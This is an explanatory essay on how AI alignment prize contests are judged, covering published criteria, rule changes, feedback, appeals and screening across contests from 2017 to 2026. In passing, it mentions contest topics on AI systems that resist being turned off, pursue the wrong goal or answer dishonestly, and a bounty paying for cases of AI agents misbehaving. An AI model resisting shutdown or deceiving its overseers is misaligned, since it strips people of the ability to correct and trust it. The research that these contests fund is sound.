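# Transparency, feedback and appeals in the judging of AI alignment prizes

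## How alignment prizes are judged and what entrants can ask for

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. An alignment prize is a contest that pays for written work on that problem, or on the risk that AI systems will not do what people intend. Entrants submit essays, research proposals or worked examples, and judges award money to the entries they like best.

A prize pays researchers after they have done the work. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, calls this "pull" funding, in contrast to the "push" funding of a grant, which a researcher receives before starting. An unsuccessful grant applicant loses the time spent applying. Someone who loses a contest has often done the research itself without being paid for it, and so has more reason than most grant applicants to want to know how the judges decided.

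The entrant is the person or team that submits the work. The organiser runs the contest and often also funds or judges it. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered to organise and judge, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the $5,000 prize and had the final say on who won.

### The main contests

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds and accepted almost any new idea about alignment that its author had posted online. The first round drew over 40 entries (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*), and the second drew 37 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The third had only 12 participants. Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize after the fourth round, which had 10 entries, because participation kept falling (2019, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*).

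Later contests had narrower topics. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or training an AI model to answer honestly when it knows the answer. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the terms. AI Alignment Awards ran two contests, one on AI systems that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, and one on AI systems that might resist being turned off.

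Two funders paid, or meant to pay, for arguments that would change their own forecasts. Nick Beckstead announced the first contest in September 2022 for the Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX went bankrupt, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, and Schukraft (2023) reported the results in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Both contests were about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human work, would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe.

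*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2025, the research group Palisade paid for reproducible cases of AI agents misbehaving. The 2026 contest in the table is related to alignment prizes but is not one. Austin (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, asked for essays on effective-altruist funding, the AI safety scene in San Francisco and forecasting. Manifund gave the results in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*.

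| Contest | Year | Funder | Entries | Awards | Money awarded | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2019 | Paul Christiano | over 40, 37, 12, 10 | 6, 5, 2, 4 | $60,000 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev |
| ELK prize | 2022 | ARC | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | Alignment Research Center |
| Future Fund worldview prize | 2022 | FTX Future Fund | no figure | none | none ($15,000 to $1.5 million per prize on offer) | Beckstead |
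| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy | 118 | 7, plus honourable mentions | $61,000, plus $1,000 per mention | AI Alignment Awards |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | Schukraft |
| Misalignment Bounty | 2025 | Palisade | 295 | 9 | $3,750 | Turtayev and colleagues |
| Manifund Essay Prize | 2026 | Manifund | no figure | 12 | $1,500 in cash | Manifund |

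The AI Alignment Prize paid $60,000 over four rounds ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000), according to the organisers' announcements. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the contest, lists the same amounts but wrongly gives their total as $50,000. The total for AI Alignment Awards is either $66,000 or $67,000, because its organisers reported five honourable mentions but listed six recipients.

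General essay contests about AI can draw more entrants than any of these. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, received over 600 essays in 2026 for three prizes, according to *Blog prize winners*.

### Why an entrant cannot check the result

Ground truth is a known correct answer, or a measurement, against which someone could score an entry. Benchmarks have it, so a developer who doubts a model's score on a set of mathematics problems can run the model again and compare its answers with the key. Most alignment prizes have no ground truth. Mowshowitz and Slepnev, for example, wanted only work about future AI more intelligent than humans, so no experiment available in 2017 could have settled whether an entry's idea would work, and Christiano's opinion of the entry determined the result.

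Open Philanthropy's judging criteria gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it might be, and the rest to how well the essay clarified the underlying concepts. An entirely correct essay could therefore score low on the first criterion if the judge already agreed with it.

Winning a prize does not show that an idea is good, either. In the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and colleagues gave John Maxwell $2,000 and said they liked the philosophical ideas around his proposal but were not fans of the proposal overall. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 from AI Alignment Awards for an entry whose proposal one judge, John Wentworth, thought not particularly promising, though he valued the grasp of the problem that it showed. Losers can conclude just as little about their ideas. Alignment Research Center told them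 that many interesting ideas had failed its test and that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign of an idea's worth.

Some organisers have found partial substitutes for ground truth. For the ELK prize, ARC published a list of counterexamples, which are imagined situations in which a training method would produce a dishonest model. A proposal had to survive all of them to win, and entrants could at least try to check this themselves. But ARC still decided the size of each prize, from $5,000 up to an advertised $50,000, partly by how promising the idea seemed, and it later admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls". Palisade relied more on testing. Turtayev and colleagues required each entry to be a self-contained software environment, ran an AI agent in it, and had a language model search the logs for real misbehaviour. Human judges then awarded prizes to the most compelling cases, under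 criteria that included "viral potential". Anyone can rerun a winning entry to see what the agent does, but that doesn't verify the judgment that it was more compelling than any of the 286 losing entries.

A short study from the think tank Rethink Priorities, which took a self-described junior generalist about 16 hours, treats subjective judging as a threat to the whole format. Its author argues that outsiders will not spend months on a problem if winning means only that five alignment researchers liked the answer, and recommends engineering tasks, where a solution visibly works or fails. In a comment under the AI Alignment Awards announcement, the researcher Sam Bowman similarly wrote that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established scientists, even if the judging was fair. The organisers replied that they too would prefer precise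 criteria, but nobody had yet defined the core problems clearly enough to allow them. That is a fair answer for theoretical work, because a contest limited to measurable results would have to drop the questions the organisers most wanted people to think about. But entrants cannot verify the outcome, so they depend on how the organiser runs the contest.

### From announcement to payment

A contest passes through seven stages: announcement, entry, screening, full reading, decision, notice and payment. Smaller contests run some of them together.

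The organiser's announcement gives the question, the deadline, the prizes and some account of how the judges will choose. Criteria are pre-registered if the organiser publishes them before entrants write and does not change them afterwards. Mowshowitz and Slepnev promised only to judge "subjectively". The official rules that AI Alignment Awards first posted gave 25% of the score for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it and 25% for admitting its limits. Complaints about changed or contradictory rules start with the announcement. One reader noticed that the AI Alignment Awards rules allowed 1,000 words and set a December deadline, while the contest's website allowed 500 words and the real deadline was in March. The organisers had accidentally posted an old version.

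Some organisers help entrants before they submit a final entry. Alignment Research Center invited rough outlines and said it would tell each author, if it had time, whether the idea was on track to qualify. It also warned that later submissions would have to address any new counterexamples it posted, so entrants who took longer could face a harder test.

Screening decides which entries the judges will read in full. Open Philanthropy screened lightly, using a panel that graded entries without knowing who wrote them and removed only those not written in good faith. The first version of the AI Alignment Awards rules gave screeners much more influence over the outcome. About ten undergraduate and graduate students were to score every essay, and only essays scoring 85 or above would reach the senior researchers. The Future Fund did not plan to read every entry. Beckstead told entrants that the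 fund would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good work, and would not explain why it had passed over any particular piece. Entrants can seldom prove that no judge opened their entry, because rejected and unread essays both get no explanation. Publishing the submissions helps only a little, and Manifund linked to what it called "all the non-slop ones" rather than to every entry.

Judges then read the entries in full and decide. Open Philanthropy had its judges reduce the good-faith entries to at least 24 finalists and then pick six winners, and Schukraft conceded that a different panel might reasonably have picked others. Judges sometimes depart from the announced terms in the entrants' favour. The AI Alignment Prize announced at most five winners and $5,000 for its first round, then named six and paid $15,000. Manifund planned three winners and named twelve, though only the first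 places received cash. Other entrants may learn the decision only by not finding their names on a list, and the complaint about unexplained rejection concerns this stage.

Then comes notice, and with it the complaint of delay. The waits that organisers have promised, from closing date to results, vary widely:

- one day for the Manifund Essay Prize
- about two weeks for the first round of the AI Alignment Prize
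- three months for the *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a neighbouring contest for essays written mainly by AI, which closed on 31 October
- up to four months for the public results of Open Philanthropy's contest, although the winners heard earlier

Delay is the easiest complaint to verify, provided that the organiser named a date.

A favourable decision does not guarantee payment. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges rated Holden Karnofsky's proposals worth $15,000 but paid nothing because he sat on ARC's board. AI Alignment Awards paid three of one winning paper's four authors but not the fourth, who had advised the contest. The worst case is cancellation, which can happen at any time before the money is transferred. FTX's bankruptcy ended the Future Fund's contest before anyone had judged it.

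### Transparency, feedback and contestability

Entrants with a grievance tend to ask for "transparency" when they may want something else. In a hypothetical case, a student enters a 3,000-word proposal for training an AI system to accept being switched off, and wins nothing.

Transparency concerns what the organiser tells everyone. For example, the organiser might post the scoring sheet, name the judges, and explain that proposals of this type lost because the training would also teach the system to press its own off switch. The student and anyone thinking of entering next year can learn from these published reasons. But if the judges overlooked an appendix that answers this objection, publishing the reasons doesn't give the student a way to tell them.

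Now suppose the organiser publishes only the winners' names, but a judge emails the student two paragraphs about the proposal. This individual feedback may help the student rewrite the proposal far more than any public statement would. But outsiders cannot see whether the judges held the winners to the same standard, and the student may still have no right of reply.

Contestability is an entrant's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. An organiser could offer it without publishing anything or sending entrants feedback, by accepting complaints for a fortnight and asking someone outside the panel to look into them. An entrant might appeal on procedure, complaining that the rules promised a full reading and the judges never opened the appendix. The contest's records may well settle that complaint. An entrant might also appeal on merit, complaining that the judges read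 the appendix and were wrong to reject its argument. That complaint is hard to settle because there is no ground truth, so a fresh judge can offer only another opinion.

The Future Fund was unusually open about its criteria. Beckstead published the fund's own probabilities and the exact thresholds to which an entrant would have to move them. But the rules ruled out individual explanations and made decisions "final and not subject to appeal". They also provided for a second panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, whom an outside company would select. Entrants could not request a review by this panel, but it would read some of the most popular or nominated entries and could recommend prizes for work that the fund had passed over.

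The AI Alignment Prize's organisers emailed comments to losing entrants who asked for them. One organiser later posted a summary of the typical feedback, which let newcomers use the advice too. When a reader asked for a list of all the first-round entries, an organiser declined, saying that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

Organizers can let entrants challenge reviews before the result is decided. When Open Philanthropy (2022) gave early notice of its contest, a commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that reviewers share their reviews with entrants, let them reply, and revise the reviews before the winners were chosen. The three-round judging process that Open Philanthropy published the following year did not include replies from entrants.

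## Criteria published in advance, and changes to the rules

Some organisers leave the choice of winners entirely to the judges. Others publish weights for their criteria, name the beliefs they want an entry to change, or tie prize money to a number. Entrants learn more from each of these methods than from the one before, but all of them leave a good deal to the judges' opinion.

### Open discretion

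Mowshowitz and Slepnev said in 2017 that they would judge the AI Alignment Prize subjectively, and they kept that freedom in later rounds. For the fourth round, they asked for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment" (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) and gave no criteria for comparing them. Entrants had to infer what the judges liked from their remarks about earlier winners. In the third round, for example, the judges praised Vanessa Kosoy for explaining why she was working on her chosen problems, and Alexander Turner for posts that started a good discussion.

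Judges with this much freedom can reward work they hadn't thought to ask for, but a losing entrant has no published standard to hold them to. Entrants can appeal on procedure only if there is a rule the judges might have broken, and here there were hardly any.

### A weighted rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with a weight for each. The rubric in the first official rules of AI Alignment Awards gave 25% of the score to understanding the problem, 50% to explaining the proposal and 25% to admitting its limits. The second criterion also covered showing how the proposal "otherwise advances the science of AI alignment". Under the same rules, every essay that scored 85 or more would earn at least $1,000, until those payments totaled $500,000.

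It is uncertain whether the judges ever used these weights. When the organisers replaced those rules, they said junior researchers would screen the essays if many people entered, but did not mention the weights.

The rubric is still useful for showing what weights do. Suppose a judge marks each criterion out of 10. Entry A is strong on understanding of the problem and frankness about the proposal's limits, but weak on explaining how the proposal would work. Entry B has the opposite strengths.

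| Entry | Understanding (25%) | Explanation (50%) | Limitations (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B, with one more point for explanation | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7.0 |

A's total is 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5, and B's is 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5. One extra point for explanation raises B's total by 0.5, and B wins. To tie again, A would need one more point on each of the other two criteria, or two more on one of them.

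An entrant can use the weights to plan, for example by giving more of the 500 words to how the proposal works than to the background. The weights also stop a judge who values frankness above everything else from openly counting it for more than 25%. But the same judge can still put entry A ahead by giving its explanation a 6 instead of a 5, and nobody can object unless the organiser has described what a 5 and a 6 look like.

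The published weights may not show which criterion matters most. If a judge's marks for understanding range from 4 to 9, that criterion can separate two entries by 1.25 points (5 × 0.25). If the same judge gives every explanation a 6 or a 7, explanation can separate them by only 0.5 points (1 × 0.5). Understanding then affects the ranking more, although it has half the weight.

The wording of a criterion also affects what judges reward. AI Alignment Awards gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal would address a problem, but an author can clearly explain a proposal that would fail. A judge could also use the phrase about advancing the science of alignment to credit almost any contribution.

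### Influence on the judges

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised to pick winners by how much they informed a panel of Open Philanthropy employees. An essay could change a panelist's central estimate of a probability, or change the shape of their probability distribution without moving that estimate. It could also clarify a concept or identify a crux, meaning a belief that a disagreement depends on, and so show what research to do next. The 67% criterion, on changing a judge's beliefs, roughly covers the changes to estimates and distributions, and the 33% criterion covers clarification.

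The organisers kept the panelists' names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, but they published the range of the panel's views. Panelists put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%, and the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, at about 5% to 50%. To accept an essay's argument for a 30% chance of AGI by 2043, the panelist with the lowest estimate would have to triple it, and the one with the highest would have to cut theirs by a third. To learn the reasons behind these estimates, entrants could read Open Philanthropy's published research, which the organisers said broadly represented the panel's views.

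Nicholas Kross, a commenter, asked whether the 67/33 split favoured one long entry or several short ones. Schukraft found this hard to answer in the abstract, but gave a preference that was probably more useful to an entrant than the weights. He would rather read three essays of 5,000 words than one of 15,000, and one of 5,000 rather than ten of 500.

David Thorstad, another commenter, objected to the criterion itself. He thought such a contest finds arguments that Open Philanthropy considers compelling, which may differ from those that actually are. A commenter called Larks replied that the contest existed to inform Open Philanthropy, which was the best judge of whether it had been informed. Larks was right about the purpose, but Thorstad's worry remains even if the funder cares only about its own decisions, because judges who think alike may miss a good argument that would have improved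 those decisions. Schukraft acknowledged this danger for essays by people with very different worldviews.

### Numerical thresholds

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) listed three propositions and said how far an entrant would have to move the Fund's probability of each to win a prize.

| Proposition | Current estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
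|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it will cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Other prizes had no thresholds. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions and the same amount for a standard critique of its position. It also offered $50,000 each for the three analyses that most informed its overall perspective.

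The result depended on one person's opinion, even though these terms look exact. In a footnote, the organisers explained that the estimates were Beckstead's own subjective probabilities, not necessarily those of the fund's staff or donors. They described them as fair betting odds, with no detailed statistical model behind them. If an essay ought to have persuaded any reasonable reader that the risk of catastrophe was 40%, but Beckstead reported that it had moved him only to 25%, the author would have missed the $500,000 prize, and nobody else could have shown that he was wrong about his own beliefs. The fund might still have paid one of the smaller sums it offered for smaller changes, but only at its discretion.

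Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, pointed out in the comments that if two essays together moved Beckstead across a threshold, perhaps only the second author would win, or neither would. An entrant with evidence on both sides would also do better to present only one side. Sempere suggested paying in proportion to how much each essay moved Beckstead's estimate.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes in probability are worth far less to a funder than their size suggests. He imagined a funder that gives early and late AGI a 50% chance each and splits its budget equally between preparing for the two. If an essay raises the probability of early AGI to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good, so the gain is about 0.01% of the budget. If the essay raises the probability to 60%, the funder moves 10% of its budget, and that money does about 10% more good, so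 the gain is about 1%, or a hundred times as much. The calculation assumes that extra spending has diminishing, logarithmic returns.

This is a good reason to pay mainly for large changes. Doing so doesn't settle what happens when two essays cross a threshold together. The fund had said only that it might share credit between them.

### Unknown beliefs and excluded arguments

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that he had started writing a case that the risk was high but felt stuck because he did not know which beliefs Beckstead's view depended on. He guessed that they had read most of the same arguments, so some other belief must explain why they disagreed.

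Beckstead replied by pointing to the part of the announcement where he had written that he was sympathetic to an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reached an overall probability of catastrophe by estimating the probability of each premise in an argument. Entrants could explain why some of Carlsmith's premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities, or propose a different set of premises with their own probabilities. In this reply, Beckstead gave entrants specific premises to address but didn't say which ones he was least sure about.

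The blogger nostalgebraist wanted to know why earlier criticism had not persuaded Beckstead. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of reports that Beckstead cited, including Tom Davidson's estimate of when AGI might arrive, and nostalgebraist read all three reviews of Davidson's report as strongly negative. Since Beckstead still relied on the report, nostalgebraist argued, new critics would be "shooting in the dark". Davidson answered that the reviews were less negative than that, that the quoted passages were mostly about false precision rather than about whether the estimate was too high or too low, and that he had published a response to each review. Those responses explained why Davidson had kept his view, but not why Beckstead had kept his, which is what entrants needed to know.

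One entrant, Trevor Klee, told a reader that he had no idea whether Beckstead had previously given any weight to the possibilities in his essay. He assumed that Beckstead had given them none, because the contest rules did not discuss them. If that assumption was wrong, the essay would have moved Beckstead's estimate less than Klee hoped, even if every argument in it was sound.

Michael St Jules, another commenter, doubted that entrants needed this information, since a decisive argument should persuade anyone. Zach Stein-Perlman agreed in principle, but thought that writing one would take a huge amount of work and mostly repeat things Beckstead had already read. Yonatan Cale suspected that changing the fund's mind would take several rounds of discussion. He also worried that entrants would attack positions the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then treat their failure as evidence that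 it had been right. So when a funder's views are unclear, entrants can waste their time and the funder can be misled. Open Philanthropy's anonymous panel made it harder for entrants to flatter a particular judge, but it also made the judges' views harder to know.

Another complaint was that the best arguments might not qualify. In the announcement, Beckstead and colleagues had said that perhaps they should be focusing on "entirely different aspects of the problem", but Michael Dickens pointed out that proving this would not change any of the three probabilities. He also expected it to be much harder to persuade the fund to cut its probability of catastrophe from 15% to 1.5% than to multiply its estimate of the cost of solving alignment by ten, though both changes would have the same effect on the value of a dollar spent.

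The commenter weeatquince listed other excluded arguments, such as the claims that a different risk to humanity is more pressing and that funders should give little weight to any long-range forecast. Each could have changed how the fund used its money.

Beckstead told Dickens that the contest was an experiment, and that the fund had started with something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". He gave a similar answer when another reader proposed rewarding essays that made the fund more confident in its existing estimates, adding that seeing the best opposing arguments would serve that purpose anyway. Simplicity is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but the fund achieved it by narrowing the question, and the judging was still subjective. The $50,000 prizes might have covered some of the excluded arguments, since they were for informing the fund's overall perspective, but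 Beckstead did not say so in his replies.

### Whether alignment problems allow precise criteria

The organisers of AI Alignment Awards had a different reason for loose criteria: the problems in their contest were still too poorly defined for anything stricter. They chose judges from the few people who had thought about these problems at length, and cared more about getting new people to think about them than about attracting established researchers.

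Sam Bowman, whose criticism they were answering, had contrasted their contest with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping with. That contest paid for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers could partly quantify the results, and they used a larger and more varied panel along with outside reviewers. Bowman admitted that the Inverse Scaling Prize raised some of the same concerns. The comparison is also limited because nobody can measure the quality of an idea for keeping future AI systems under control the way they can measure a model's score on a task.

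The organisers of AI Alignment Awards also replied to Bowman that they had consulted several machine-learning researchers before the launch, and that none had called the contest extremely weird. Another commenter was unconvinced and guessed that over 60% of the people in their own lab would react badly, for example by concluding that the alignment community was dismissive of ordinary science. The commenter acknowledged that the researchers' feedback might settle the matter, depending on who had given it, but neither side had much evidence.

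A stronger objection is that organisers can describe their judging more precisely even when they can't define the problem more precisely. They could publish a sample essay with its marks, or say whether they prefer a new idea with a known flaw to a safer version of an old one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) showed that this is possible for theoretical work in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, where it listed the counterexamples a proposal had to survive even though nobody had solved the problem. ARC had first written a long technical report on the problem, which few organisers would have time to do. Even then, it warned that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise. The organisers of AI Alignment Awards had a good excuse for not measuring whether proposals were correct, but less of one for leaving entrants to guess what earned a high mark.

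### What pre-registration can do for a contest

Scientists pre-register a study by filing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan includes their hypothesis, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can compare the plan with the published paper, which makes it harder for researchers to try twenty analyses, report the one that worked and present it as the test they had always intended. Researchers may still explore the data in other ways, as long as they tell readers which analyses they had not planned.

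Contest judges face a similar temptation. A judge who admires an essay, or its author, can decide afterwards that the contest was about whatever that essay does well. If the organiser published the criteria in advance, entrants can at least see when the winner doesn't meet those criteria. An organiser loses this benefit by adding a test it never announced, such as Manifund's filter for "slop".

Publishing a prize's criteria in advance constrains its judges less than pre-registration constrains a scientist. A researcher who registers a trial of a blood-pressure drug has to accept the readings, and a critic can rerun the registered analysis on the same data. Judges who promise to reward essays that clarify concepts have to decide for themselves how well each essay does so, and two of them can give the same essay a 4 and an 8 without either breaking the rules. Advance publication can stop an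 organiser from changing the criteria to suit a favourite, but a judge can still mark a favourite generously.

Strict criteria can also exclude a good entry that nobody expected. To address this, ARC announced from the start that it would offer intermediate prizes for proposals that were interesting in ways it had not listed. Entrants could not plan for such a prize.

Schukraft and Favaloro published Open Philanthropy's criteria almost twelve weeks before the deadline, which gave new entrants time to use them. But Open Philanthropy also accepted work published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund launched its contest. Anyone who had already finished an essay for the Future Fund saw the new criteria only after writing it.

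### Clarifying, improving and worsening the terms

A change to the rules may clarify them, make them better for entrants or make them worse. It isn't always obvious which, and the same change can help one entrant and hurt another.

The Future Fund set limits in advance on how it could change its rules. Beckstead and colleagues allowed themselves to alter any rule until 7 October 2022, two weeks after the launch. From then until the planned deadline of 23 December, they could only clarify conditions that were unclear or had "wacky unintended results". This gave readers a chance to find faults before most entrants had done much work. On the second day, Leon Lang objected to the requirement to publish on one of three forums and suggested a submission form as an alternative. The announcement now includes a form for work published elsewhere, so the fund apparently took the advice. The fund did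 not change the deadline, though a commenter called Linch wanted six months or a year instead of three months. Linch argued that people with jobs need notice to arrange time off and that new arguments take time to develop.

After 7 October, Beckstead continued to answer questions about what counted. On 19 October he said that a future with 1% or less of humanity's potential value would count as a catastrophe, even if it seemed wonderful by today's standards. A future that went wrong because an AI system faithfully followed someone's mistaken values would not count.

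His answer on 1 November was closer to a change. According to the announcement, AI systems that caused human extinction would automatically count as AGI. Finn Hambly asked whether this included somebody using AI to create a deadly virus. Beckstead said it did not, and conceded that he had not worded the definition perfectly. For most entrants this was only a clarification, but anyone who had relied on the literal wording for the previous five weeks would have lost part of their argument.

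The fund did need some power of this kind. A commenter called TruePath had warned that he would exploit the wording unless the fund tightened it, for example by arguing that a nuclear war was fairly likely anyway and that AGI would probably be involved somewhere in the events leading to it. That argument could raise the stated probability while giving the fund almost no information about AGI. A fair way to tell a clarification from a new rule is to ask whether a careful entrant could have read the original terms that way. TruePath plainly knew what the fund meant, but someone who relied on the sentence about extinction might not have.

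Changes that benefit entrants can also be unfair, although entrants rarely complain about them. When the AI Alignment Prize tripled its first-round pool from $5,000 to $15,000 after the entries were in, no entrant was worse off, but people who had stayed away because $5,000 seemed too little had no chance to reconsider. For the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev described $10,000 as the minimum pool, so the $20,000 they paid was within their terms. ARC went outside its terms by giving 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, when it had advertised prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Its main prizes ran from $5,000 to $20,000, so nobody received the advertised maximum.

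Mowshowitz and Slepnev also limited each participant to one entry in the fourth round, though it could have several parts. People had previously sent lists of entries on different topics. The change was worse for anyone with several unrelated ideas, but the organisers announced it as the round opened, along with a longer entry period of five and a half months, so entrants could choose their best idea before they started.

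The ELK deadline was less settled. ARC first planned to judge proposals as they arrived until the end of January 2022, but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader replied that they were hesitant because they could easily spend weeks on a proposal and then find the contest closed. A fixed date, even a very close one, would have been easier to plan for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later set a deadline of 15 February for the remaining proposals, when it announced its first winners. It had by then judged the proposals sent before 14 January. An organiser added in the comments that the actual deadline was whenever they checked their email on the 16th, usually around 10 a.m. Pacific time. The later date helped people who were still working and did little harm to those who had hurried, because ARC had promised at least $5,000 to every proposal that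 passed its test. In a contest with a fixed number of prizes, the same extension would have meant more competitors for the early entrants.

ARC's growing list of counterexamples was a bigger risk for entrants. ARC might add to the list whenever several people sent in a similar idea, so someone still writing up that idea could find that it no longer qualified. ARC had explained this procedure in advance, and it kept ARC from paying repeatedly for one idea, but entrants could not predict which idea ARC would rule out next.

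### Why late changes do more harm

A rule change does less damage before people start work, because they can still decide not to enter. Suppose a researcher values her time at $40 an hour and expects to spend 100 hours on an essay, or $4,000 of her time. She thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average, so she enters. If the organiser halves the prize before she begins, her chance is worth only $2,500, so she doesn't enter and loses nothing.

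Now suppose the organiser halves the prize after she has worked for 80 hours. Finishing will cost her another $800 and still gives her a chance worth $2,500, so she carries on. She has then spent $4,000 of her time for an average return of $2,500, and would have been $1,500 better off if she had never started. The organiser may see just as many entries as before and conclude that nobody minded. Changing the contest's subject can hurt her even more than cutting the prize, because her 80 hours of work may not fit the new subject.

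By the same logic, whatever contest law permits, an organiser can make a late change fairly by applying the new rule only to the next round, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev did with the limit on entries, or by letting people who have already started choose between the old terms and the new ones.

Entrants to the Future Fund's contest had no such choice after FTX collapsed. When Open Philanthropy gave early notice of its own contest, it recognised that many people had already put significant time into their entries, and it later made that work eligible. But the terms that Schukraft and Favaloro published offered top prizes of $50,000 instead of $1.5 million, and the organisers warned that they would find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with. They also dropped the question about AGI by 2100, so anyone who had written about that date had to rework the essay to fit one of the two remaining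 questions.

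## Screening: which entries the judges read

Published criteria help an entrant only if someone applies them to the entry. Judges in a large contest rarely have time to read everything, so the organiser sorts the entries first. Someone checks that each entry meets the formal rules, such as the deadline and length limit. Readers, or sometimes software, then pick out the entries that look promising. The judges read those in full, and the organiser rejects the rest.

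Screening can remove most entries before the judges read any. In 2025 the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS) offered $100,000 for proposals on conscious AI, a neighbouring subject. Its staff screened 56 letters of intent and only eight finalists went to the expert judges, according to IONS's *How to Conceive of a Conscious AI* (2025). Small contests can sometimes skip screening. EA Berkeley, a university effective-altruism group, ran a contest for plain explanations of AI safety papers. All five judges worked on alignment, and two of them scored every submission.

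Judges can still reject a weak entry that a screener passes, though reading it wastes some of their time. But if a screener drops a good entry, nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because the judges never see the entry and its author doesn't know why it lost. An organiser could estimate how often screeners drop good entries by giving the judges a random sample of the rejects.

### Signals and their errors

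Screeners work quickly by using signs of quality that are easier to check than quality itself. Each can mislead them in both directions.

| Signal | Good entries it can miss | Weak entries it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Essays posted late, or on a subject the forum's readers don't care about | Essays that tell those readers what they already think |
| Recommendations from trusted people | Work by someone outside their circle | Work by their friends and colleagues |
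| A quick skim | Essays whose main argument comes late or needs expert knowledge | Tidy essays with a mistake in the middle |
| The author's reputation | A newcomer's first serious work | Routine work by a known researcher |
| AI-text detectors | Good ideas that an AI model helped to write up, and human writing that the detector flags by mistake | Poor human writing, and AI text that imitates a human author |

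### The Future Fund and the ten-minute skim

The Future Fund had told entrants that it would not read everything or explain its choices. It planned to use the first two of these signals. Beckstead said the winner of a large prize would probably publish an argument that got a lot of positive attention or that someone the fund trusted pointed out. The fund would then engage with it seriously, probably by talking to the author, and change its mind.

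The fund's second panel, the superforecasters, would also start from votes and nominations, so an unpopular essay by an unknown author could fail to reach either panel.

One commenter defended the use of votes because the fund might receive hundreds or thousands of entries. Many experts read the three forums where most entrants would post, the commenter argued, so their votes and criticisms would help the judges find strong essays and spot obvious flaws. Another commenter replied that those experts already shared the fund's views or were even more pessimistic about AI. That is a serious problem for a contest meant to find out whether the fund was wrong, since people who agreed with the fund would have helped choose which disagreements it read.

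A third commenter wanted someone to look at every entry, even if only an intern "skimming it for 10 minutes". The commenter cited Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a 2022 contest for essays on new areas of philanthropy. According to the commenter, half of the winners had attracted essentially no votes or discussion and forecasters had not expected them to win, so Open Philanthropy could easily have missed them if it hadn't committed to reading every entry.

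The results partly support this. Smith, in *Cause Exploration Prizes*, announced one top prize of $25,000, three second prizes of $15,000 and 20 honourable mentions of $500, chosen from over 150 good-faith entries. "Half the winners" can only mean two of the top four, the essays on sickle cell disease and shareholder activism. The claim about forecasts is correct for both. Austin, who later ran the Manifund prize, commented under Open Philanthropy's *Cause Exploration Prizes* announcement that the prediction-market site Manifold had run a tournament on the results and that none of its forecasters had bet on either essay.

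The claim about votes is too strong. On the EA Forum's *Cause Exploration Prizes* page, the sickle cell essay later had 28 points, but the shareholder activism essay had 66, more than most entries. The other two top winners had 116 and 268. Winning may have brought all four some extra votes. The essay with 268 points also had longer to collect them. It went up in early June, whereas Open Philanthropy posted the sickle cell essay for its anonymous author in mid-August, about three weeks before the results.

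Austin's figures also allow a rough test of votes as a screening method. Nine of the ten entries with the most votes won something, compared with about one in six of all entries. But a judge who read only those ten would have found only nine of the 24 winners and missed two of the four best, so having fewer votes was a poor reason to skip an essay.

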